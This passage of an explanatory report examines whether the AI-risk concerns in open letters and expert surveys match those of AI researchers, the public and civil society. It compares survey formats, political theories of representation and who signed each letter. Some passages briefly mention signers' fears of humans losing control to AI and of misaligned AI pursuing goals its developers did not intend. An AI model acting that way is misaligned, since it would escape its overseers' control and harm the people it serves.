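# How representative are expert AI risk concerns of wider public and civil society worries about AI?

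## What would it mean for experts' worries about AI to be representative?

Over the past decade, scientists, company leaders and campaigners have issued public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Many were open letters, which people or organisations endorse by name. Some of the best-known warnings are about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who fear this are mostly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

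It is hard to tell from the headline survey numbers whether the people behind these warnings speak for anyone else, because the numbers seem to contradict each other. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers around the world "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Extinction looks like a fringe worry in the first survey and a mainstream one in the second. The surveys polled different people two years apart, but they also asked different questions, which alone could be enough to produce a gap of this size.

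The comparison involves six overlapping groups. Signatories are the people and organisations that have endorsed an open letter. AI researchers are the people who do or publish research on AI, a far larger group, and most of them have not signed any such letter. The public means ordinary adults, usually of one country. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, rights groups, churches and consumer bodies. Affected groups are the people whose work, rights, health or surroundings AI already changes or is likely to change most. Policymakers have to decide which of these people to listen to. A translator who belongs to a union, for example, is part of the public, civil society and an affected group. The term "AI expert" is looser than any of these, and surveys define it differently. O'Donovan and colleagues, for instance, contacted people with papers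 in an online archive.

People who work on the dangers of AI have also long been split between those who focus on catastrophe from future systems and those who focus on harm AI does now, such as discrimination or spreading false information. Many people worry about both, but some in the second group think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting.

Both camps have a stake in the surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as "a corrective" to the field of AI safety, and they complain that an organisation focused on existential risk ran an earlier survey of researchers. Both surveys are still worth considering, but readers have good reason to check the wording.

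### Three meanings of "representative"

A critic who calls AI experts unrepresentative may mean that they are unlike the wider public, that they worry about different things than the public does, or that nobody asked them to speak for the public.

The first complaint is about what political theorists call descriptive representation, meaning how closely the people who speak resemble those they speak for. The researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey did not resemble the general population: 81% described their gender as male and 71% had a PhD.

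Political theorists have long disagreed about how much representatives need to resemble the people they represent. Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* still shapes the debate, thought people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she also held that judging representatives by resemblance leaves no room for accountability, because a body can mirror the population perfectly and still ignore it. Anne Phillips answered that people from excluded groups bring up interests that everyone else has overlooked. Jane Mansbridge argued that resemblance matters in some circumstances and not in others. It matters, for example, when people's interests are still "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet put them into words. People's interests in AI fit that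 description rather well. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that in a survey Pew published in 2025, a third of US adults were not sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally.

Resemblance to the public is still a limited measure of how well experts represent it. A woman who runs an AI laboratory shares her gender with half the public but differs from almost everyone in most other respects.

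The second complaint is about priority match, the degree to which two groups rank the same harms as most pressing. Surveys can measure this. The closest concept in Pitkin's scheme is substantive representation, which means acting in the interest of the represented. Priority match is narrower because it concerns only whether the rankings agree, not what anyone does about them. It also doesn't require likeness, since a group of male computer scientists might worry about exactly what the public worries about. Still, a group's make-up probably has some effect on its priorities. In the 2024 researcher survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

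Representation can also mean having a mandate to speak for others. Pitkin called this formalistic representation and divided it into authorization (how someone gets the standing to act for others) and accountability (how those others can punish or correct them). The signatories fail this test, since no one elected them and no one can vote them out. Most campaign groups fail it too, so anyone who objects that worried scientists lack a mandate has to make the same objection to rights groups. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, the political theorist Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives can sometimes represent people democratically.

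On Wendy Salkin's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating them as one. If a parliamentary committee asks one famous scientist what AI researchers think, that scientist now represents AI researchers in the committee's eyes, even if no researcher agreed to it and the scientist would rather not. Salkin adds that this is not authorization. It gives the person influence but leaves open whether they ought to have it.

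A defender of the experts might reply that a good representative sometimes ignores what people currently want. Theorists distinguish delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, from trustees, who use their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement and would betray them by sacrificing it to their opinion. An expert who warns about a danger that most people have never considered acts much more like a trustee than a delegate. Unlike Burke, though, the experts were not elected, which weakens the comparison.

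Whether experts' worries are representative is a separate question from whether they are right. If an engineer says a bridge is about to collapse, we should check by inspecting the bridge rather than polling drivers. Experts and the public may also share a worry because they read the same alarming headlines, and both may be wrong. Representativeness matters when deciding what to do first. Suppose there are ten weak bridges and money to repair two. Engineers can estimate which will fail soonest, but which failure would be worst depends partly on what people value, and on that question drivers have as much standing as engineers. Warnings about AI usually mix these two kinds of claim. Judging whether something could happen takes expertise, but judging whether it should be a global priority also depends on what people value.

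### How the question changes the answer

Most of the confusion in the survey numbers arises because different question formats measure different mixtures of salience (how readily a concern comes to mind, or whether it ranks first) and agreement (whether a person agrees with the concern when asked about it).

Answers to an open-text question, such as the one O'Donovan and colleagues used, depend heavily on salience because respondents get no list to choose from. Geer (1991) tested the format in an experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* and concluded that, on balance, the answers do reflect people's important concerns. But the format is expensive, so Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, left an open question about risks out of a large survey and put it to about 1,500 British adults separately in summer 2024. Many people also leave the box empty, and some groups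 do so more than others, according to Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors*. Of the 4,260 researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' data, about one in eight wrote nothing. Sorting the answers into categories also takes judgement. For example, the 3.4% for existential risk excludes a separate category for "alignment and control", at 4.0%, and some of the people in it may have had much the same fear.

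A tick-list reminds people of worries they would not have thought of, and discourages them from mentioning others. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them in the 2008 US presidential election. When voters were given a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy; without the list, 35% named it. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who did not hear it. In a tick-list, people may also choose as many items as they like, so a worry can collect a lot of ticks without being anyone's main one.

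A forced ranking makes people put some concerns below others. The simplest version is a choice between two, as in the same Quinnipiac poll, where 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This doesn't mean that the 52% are unconcerned about autonomous agents.

An agree-or-disagree item covers one worry at a time, so respondents can agree without weighing that worry against others. People with less education and less information about a subject also tend to agree more with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. This is a particular problem when comparing the public with experts, because it can raise agreement among the public more than among people with doctorates. Quinnipiac's question uses four levels of concern instead of "agree" and "disagree", but it still covers only one worry.

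Finally, a survey can ask for a probability. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked 2,778 researchers for the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Estimates for events this remote may be less precise than they look. A forecasting project that published its results in 2023 asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. When people from the same sample saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million.

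An invented example shows how far the formats can diverge even when nobody changes their mind. Take 100 people. Seventy of them are concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, 35 say jobs, 25 say scams and fake videos, 15 say privacy, 10 say children's schooling, 5 say extinction, and the last 10 say something else or nothing. The same 100 people might answer the five formats like this:

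| Question | Result for extinction (invented) |
|---|---|
| "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 5 people name it |
| "Rank your top three from this list" | 20 people include it |
| "Tick everything on this list that worries you" | 45 people tick it |
| "Do you agree that you are concerned AI could cause human extinction?" | 70 people agree |
| "What is the chance of this by 2100?" | median answer of 2% |

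The 5 people who name extinction first are among the 70 who are concerned about it. The other 65 worry more about something else, perhaps because it is nearer or more likely to happen to them. So "70% are concerned about extinction" and "5% see it as the main worry" are both true. One figure doesn't determine the other. If 5 of the 100 people name extinction first, anywhere from 5 to 100 could be concerned about it.

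Suppose that 100 researchers hold exactly these views as well. A pollster who asked the researchers the open question and the public the agree-or-disagree item would get 5% and 70%, and might report a large gap between two groups that think the same. Conversely, if only 15 of the researchers were concerned about extinction, and 5 of those still named it first, the open question would show a perfect match and miss a 55-point gap in concern. Any claim that the two groups' priorities match requires asking both groups the same question.

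Earlier research met the same problem with other threats. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined it for nuclear weapons. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) examined it for climate change, in a September 2009 experiment with a national sample of US adults. One group named the most important problem facing the country today, and 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. Another group named the problem that would be most serious for the world in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", and 25% mentioned global warming or the environment, more than any other problem. In this group 10% mentioned the economy or unemployment, compared with 49% in the first. Both questions were open-text, so wording can change the answers greatly even when the format stays the same. Existential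 risk from AI, like global warming, is worldwide and mostly in the future, and some people may leave it out because they expect someone to deal with it.

People are also more likely to name dangerous AI as a worry in their own words if they have already answered several survey questions about it. The share of respondents who were asked the question matters too. In a 2025 Pew survey of US adults, 17% of those explaining why they saw high risks in AI wrote about loss of control. But Pew asked only the 57% who had rated the risks as high, so the 17% comes to roughly 10% of all adults.

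Low salience may mean that people have considered a danger and ranked it low, or that they have hardly thought about it. Logan (2025) argues in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that low salience and low knowledge help explain why the public and security elites differ over nuclear weapons. If the same is true of AI, the gap between experts and the public could narrow or widen as people hear more about it.

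### Who answers

Even a perfectly worded question can give misleading results if the people who answer it aren't representative. One cause is self-selection bias, which arises because people choose whether to answer a survey or sign a letter. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, and assume there was some self-selection.

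A low response rate biases a survey only when the people who reply differ from those who don't on what the survey measures. For example, 100 of 1,000 researchers might rank extinction as their top worry. If 20% of those 100 reply, but only 6% of the other 900 do, the pollster receives 20 replies from the first group and 54 from the second, and 27% of respondents put extinction first. Had both groups replied at the same rate, however low, the figure would have been 10%. In practice the bias could run either way, because a survey about AI risk may attract both people who are frightened of AI and people who are fed up with hearing about it. Weighting the answers by age or sex, as pollsters routinely do, will not fix this, because the missing people differ in how much they care about the subject.

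Comparisons between two question wordings are more reliable than single percentages. Yeager and colleagues ran one of their later experiments on an online panel in which only 2.1% of the people invited took part. Mentions of global warming or the environment still rose from 1% with one wording to 21% with the other, much as in their better sample, because they assigned the wordings at random.

People who sign open letters are entirely self-selected. A survey at least lets people record their disagreement, and researchers can calculate its response rate. Someone who thinks a letter is wrong doesn't sign it, and readers of the final list can't distinguish that person from someone who never saw the letter, disliked one phrase in it, or worried about what an employer would say.

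## Who signs the open letters, and what do the signers themselves fear?

A self-selected list of signers can still be informative if readers know what the signers agreed to and how the organisers found them. The best-known collective warnings about AI are five open letters published between March 2023 and July 2026. Their demands range from an outright ban to help with designing a way to slow or stop AI development, and who signed each letter depends a lot on what it demanded.

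### The five letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to step in if the laboratories didn't stop quickly, and also asked for new regulators, watermarks on AI-made content and liability for harm. The institute is a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its letter raised the concerns that machines might flood people's information channels with propaganda, take all the jobs or replace humans, and that humans might lose control of civilisation. Someone who cared only about propaganda or jobs therefore had a reason to sign.

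The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy, published its *Statement on AI Risk* (here called the extinction statement) two months later. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date and makes no request of any particular company or government. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to see how many others shared those concerns.

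Two more letters followed in autumn 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. It asks governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and lists dangers including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports going ahead.

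*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an open letter from employees of frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models. They write that these companies may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems building better AI systems, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI progress. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

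| Letter | Published | Demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | None beyond treating the risk as a global priority | Several hundred |
| Red Lines call | 22 September 2025 | International agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations |
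| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | US support for tools to pace automated AI research | 1,134 at launch |

The number of signatories depends on when they were counted. *Pacing the Frontier* soon had 1,171 names and then 1,224. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the superintelligence statement had 32,214 signatories shortly after its release. It later had about four times as many. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports over 50,000 for the pause letter in less than two months. That figure is hard to reconcile with the institute's own counter, or with the "more than 30,000" that its executive director reported a year after publication in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

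Only the extinction statement is solely about extinction. The superintelligence statement mentions it in a preamble, after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't use the word. Mowshowitz would have liked more explicit language about existential risk, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* he counts the omission as good drafting, because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". It also means that we can infer little from the number of signatories about how many of them fear extinction.

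### How names get onto the lists

Organisers usually write a letter with a small circle of advisers and approach well-known people before publishing it. The Future of Life Institute explains in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several organisations working on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign it. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The letter's date, 22 March, is a poor guide to when people signed, since Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March for his signature in its notice *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

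Early signers attract later ones. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the pause letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he told Struckman and Kupiec that he saw "a potential for public impact" because of who else had signed. Signatures are therefore less independent than answers to a private survey. A hundred people who sign partly because Bengio did are weaker evidence than a hundred who reach the same view separately.

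After someone shared the pause letter on social media while it was still under embargo, people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. Within days, the Future of Life Institute said that it had improved its checking process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. Under its published rules, every signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. The institute calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared their support. For the much shorter extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety confirmed every name by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

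These checks establish that a person exists and meant to sign, but they don't make the totals comparable. When the superintelligence statement's count stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 signatures that Ekō, a campaign group, had collected through its own petition with the same text. Organisers may also change the names signers give. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" appears on *Pacing the Frontier* under that pseudonym, but he later wrote that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had thought the pseudonym was cooler.

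Open letters recruit signers through existing networks, which are unusually dense in AI safety. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace the field to overlapping communities interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously to what we should do today). They argue that these groups merged into one community, built with the help of large donations and sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Some of the donors signed the letters themselves. The extinction statement's signatories include Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of its grants, and both co-chief executives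 of Longview Philanthropy, another funder.

None of this makes the signatories insincere. People who fear a catastrophe have good reason to fund work to prevent it, and anyone organising a letter starts with the people they know. But someone outside these circles was less likely to be invited early, whatever they thought about AI.

### What kinds of people signed

Nobody seems to have published a name-by-name study of who signed the AI letters, but a study of letters signed by mathematicians offers a model. In 2019 a journal of the American Mathematical Society published an essay against diversity statements, in which applicants for academic jobs describe how they would support inclusion. Three public letters followed. One defended the statements, one called for open debate, and one opposed making the statements mandatory. For *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity*,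 Topaz, Cart and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to look up each signatory's gender, ethnicity, job and institution. An answer counted if at least three of four workers agreed. If they didn't, the team got a fifth answer and still required three to match. Women made up 51% of those who signed only the letter defending diversity statements, but 16% of those who signed only the letter calling for debate.

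The method has problems that would also affect a study of AI letters. The workers guessed signers' gender and ethnicity from names, photographs and web pages. The team had to remove joke entries such as "Donald J. Trump, University of Washington, D.C.". When it checked 72 records by hand, it found four mistakes in job titles and one doubtful ethnicity. Six of the ten authors disclose that they drafted and signed the first letter. Most importantly, Topaz and colleagues could describe the difference between the groups but not explain it. Women may have held different views, or the letters may have circulated through different professional networks.

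The extinction statement allows a rougher count, because the Center for AI Safety lists each signatory's job and labels nearly all of them as either AI scientists or other notable figures. Of the first 100 signatories, 52 are labeled "AI Scientists". By listed employer, 51 of the 100 worked at universities or research institutes, 26 worked at companies that develop AI models, and 23 worked elsewhere or had retired from public office. (People with both university and company posts are counted under companies.) Of the 51 academics, 33 worked in the United States, five in Britain, four each in Canada and China, three in South Korea, one each in France and Germany, and none in Africa, Latin America or India.

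The list does not give gender, but first names suggest that about a fifth of the 100 are women, which would be close to the share among the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. This estimate is rough because first names are a less reliable guide than the photographs and pronouns that the mathematicians' study used. The first 100 are also not a sample of the whole list. It opens with Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the Center put its most prominent supporters at the top. Company executives probably become rarer further down.

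More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors signed the pause letter within about a week of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. A chief executive can head a firm of any size in any industry, so the first figure is weak evidence about the AI industry. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* has a wider geographic range. Its initial signatories include a judge of Senegal's supreme court, an education official from Lagos, and the heads of digital-policy organisations in Tanzania and Kenya. They also include 38 employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them researchers and engineers rather than executives.

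For *Pacing the Frontier*, the natural breakdown is by employer. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask searched the list for company names and compared the totals with staff numbers on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic had the smallest staff of the three but supplied almost half of all the signatures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees probably risked little by signing. Across the three companies, 96% of staff had not signed that evening. Many of them may not have seen the letter, and many have jobs unrelated to research. The 4% who signed included many senior people, and the first 20 names on the website include the chief scientists of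 OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

Some signers also move between academia and industry. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement in 2023 as professors at Berkeley, and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 as vice-presidents at Meta and Google. At least five others among those first 20 names had also signed the extinction statement, so adding up the signatures on several letters counts some people more than once.

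Writing a newspaper opinion piece takes more effort than signing an open letter, and it needs an editor's approval. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023, and sorted them by author and by the kind of risk central to the argument. "Long-term" risk meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, while "short-term" risk meant concrete problems here and now.

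| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

Academics dominated the debate, and only they and people in industry wrote about long-term risk. The published figures for every group except the academics do not quite add up to their totals, but this pattern is clear enough. Academic computer scientists appear 15 times in the data, 13 times for short-term risk, twice for no risk and never for long-term risk. The academics' long-term articles came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one person wrote all four of the mathematicians' articles.

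These numbers are small, and one country's opinion pages may not resemble another's. Bruinsma and colleagues also split the articles among three readers, and one of the team had co-written two of the articles, though a colleague classified those. Still, the study is a useful corrective to the extinction statement, where computer scientists are prominent. Newspaper readers in Sweden would have encountered the same fear mainly through academics in other fields, including one who raised it repeatedly.

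### From scientists to Steve Bannon

Some signers of the early letters came from outside science and technology. The extinction statement's signatories include the musician Grimes, the actor Ramy Youssef, a US congressman and former leaders of Nepal and Estonia. Such signers became far more prominent in 2025. The Red Lines organisers advertised the support of 11 former heads of state and ministers, and in their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they presented the campaign as moving beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy.

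Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists evangelical Christian leaders, the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and the former Irish president Mary Robinson among the signatories of the superintelligence statement. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that the argument had previously been mostly "the nerds versus the nerds". The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the same side, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

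Much of this breadth was deliberate. According to Castanet, the organisers included Bannon and Beck to try to reach Donald Trump's political movement. That doesn't make their support less real, but the variety of names partly reflects whom the organisers contacted, and a celebrity's signature isn't evidence of what the celebrity's audience thinks. The list does show that people who disagree about most other things accepted the same 30 words. The institute has since tried to build a similarly broad coalition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026.

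The coalition lost the heads of the AI companies as it gained politicians and entertainers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major US developers about the 2025 call for a ban but didn't expect any of them to sign, because he thought they were trapped by competition. Amodei did sign a 2026 letter asking the government to help with coordination, but it leaves the companies free to carry on for now. Even when a letter demands more, a signature can be hard to interpret. Elon Musk was the best-known supporter of the pause letter, and Castanet reports that he was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

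### Why people signed the pause letter

The best evidence about signers' motives comes from two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec. In spring 2023, for a course paper, they emailed the first hundred signers of the pause letter whose addresses were public, plus nearly all the early signers with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through an online form. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads, and the interviewees came from five continents.

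Almost none of them had much hope when they signed that a six-month pause would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. They were more divided on whether a pause was desirable. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit", and several others agreed. Quite a few thought six months was unrealistic or the wrong step. James Koppel, a software specialist, went furthest. He thought nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all, because even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be too much.

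They did agree that AI was moving too fast, and they used the letter to tell different audiences. Some had developers in mind. Reiner believed the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since no firm wants to slow down alone. Others wanted regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Many wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who does technical research on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy with that outcome even if the moratorium failed.

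Several respondents signed a letter they didn't much like. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". He valued the letter because it was the first time so many technology leaders had publicly said AI was too important to leave to the free market. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged at the time that not every signatory agreed with it completely.

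Many respondents shared an underlying complaint that companies were releasing systems whose inner workings nobody understood. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by trial and error), compared this to a civil engineer thinking of a new kind of bridge and letting the public try it out. Struckman and Kupiec write that a large majority of respondents did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenarios. Vardi said "Doomsday is not upon us" and preferred to talk about present dangers.

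The interviewees feared harms that newspaper readers would recognize. Most mentioned job losses, and several thought misinformation was among the most urgent problems. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails, while Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, worried about criminals who clone a person's voice to fake a kidnapping. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about the use of AI in war. Reiner thought a few companies were becoming more powerful than most countries. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators, who look at disturbing material all day for low pay and without psychological support. Very few interviewees mentioned the environment.

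In this group at least, people who signed a letter about losing control of civilisation often worried mainly about something else. The interviews don't show how common that was among all the signatories. The students did not sample at random, and their pool leaned towards MIT and towards people prominent enough to get an early invitation. People with mixed feelings may also have been keener to explain themselves than people who agreed with the letter. An interview about "the state of AI" in general also leaves more room for everyday harms than a question about what would be worst.

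Some of the same people also signed later statements. Isola and Barto signed the extinction statement, and Vardi and Winfield signed the Red Lines call. Isola is an example of the gap between salience and agreement, because he told the students that weapons worried him most but also endorsed the sentence that makes reducing the risk of extinction a global priority.

### What signers wrote in 2025 and 2026

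Nobody has interviewed the signatories of the later letters in the same way, but some of them attached comments. Comments on the superintelligence statement are mostly about what AI should be used for. Prince Harry wrote that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt supported tools that cure diseases and strengthen national security, but objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. His complaints are mainly about existing products, although the text he signed would ban only a future technology. Stuart Russell, whose comment was closest to the statement itself, argued that it simply demanded adequate safety measures from an industry whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction, and was hardly a ban.

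The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are more about speed. Of the 12 people whose comments the website displays most prominently, ten mention the pace of progress or the race between developers. Leo Gao of OpenAI fears an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps getting better at improving AI, and says that no developer is willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, expects new models every couple of weeks to raise the stakes of misuse and of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Song points to AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google writes about governance and the public interest, and her comment resembles those of 2025.

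Part of the contrast comes from who was speaking. Journalists chose the celebrities' remarks in 2025, whereas the 2026 comments come from people who build AI for a living and were responding to a letter about pace. Only 76 of the 1,171 employees on the list at that point had left a comment, and those 76 may well have had the strongest views.

As in 2023, people signed the same statement for different reasons. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, a long-standing campaigner against building superintelligence, would have written the 2025 statement differently but supported it anyway. In 2026 John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure what the tools should look like and hoped they wouldn't become excessive, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately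 pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred planning ahead to reacting in a panic.

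## Do the best-known warnings reflect what AI researchers in general think?

Most AI researchers have signed none of these letters, so the signatures don't show what the rest of the field thinks. The largest attempt to find out is a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran in summer 2024 and wrote up in March 2026. They conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and represent the field poorly. They are right that researchers worry about far more than extinction, but their data don't show that few researchers take extinction seriously, and an older survey suggests that many do.

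### What researchers name first

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so the UCL team built a list from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal accepts them. The team collected 43,325 papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or language. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them at random, sending two reminders and offering no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers the 4,260 who finished and also ticked a consent box.

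This broad definition of an AI researcher includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. A student who helped with one paper in 2020 was as likely to be invited as the head of a famous laboratory. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%). The survey was only in English, which probably lowered the Chinese share.

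The open question about researchers' single biggest worry drew 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, the team revised the scheme, and all the answers then went into 51 categories. An answer could go into as many as three. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this by hand over a summer and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the result. These are the eight most common worries, followed by the two closest to the open letters:

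| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among the researchers' concerns. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Many researchers were therefore worried less about the technology than about what people do with it. According to Karanam, few of them said which uses they meant, so "misuse" may have meant students cheating or terrorists designing a virus. Another 1.4% said that nothing worried them, and 1.0% worried that progress might stall.

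Women were more concerned about bias than men were. Company researchers were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none of them named the environment. About the same share of university and company researchers named existential risk.

Researchers' worries differed more according to whether they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks). Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. It makes sense that people who doubt AGI will arrive worry little about what it might do. But those who expected AGI were also more likely to want AI developed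 as quickly as possible.

### Researchers and the British public

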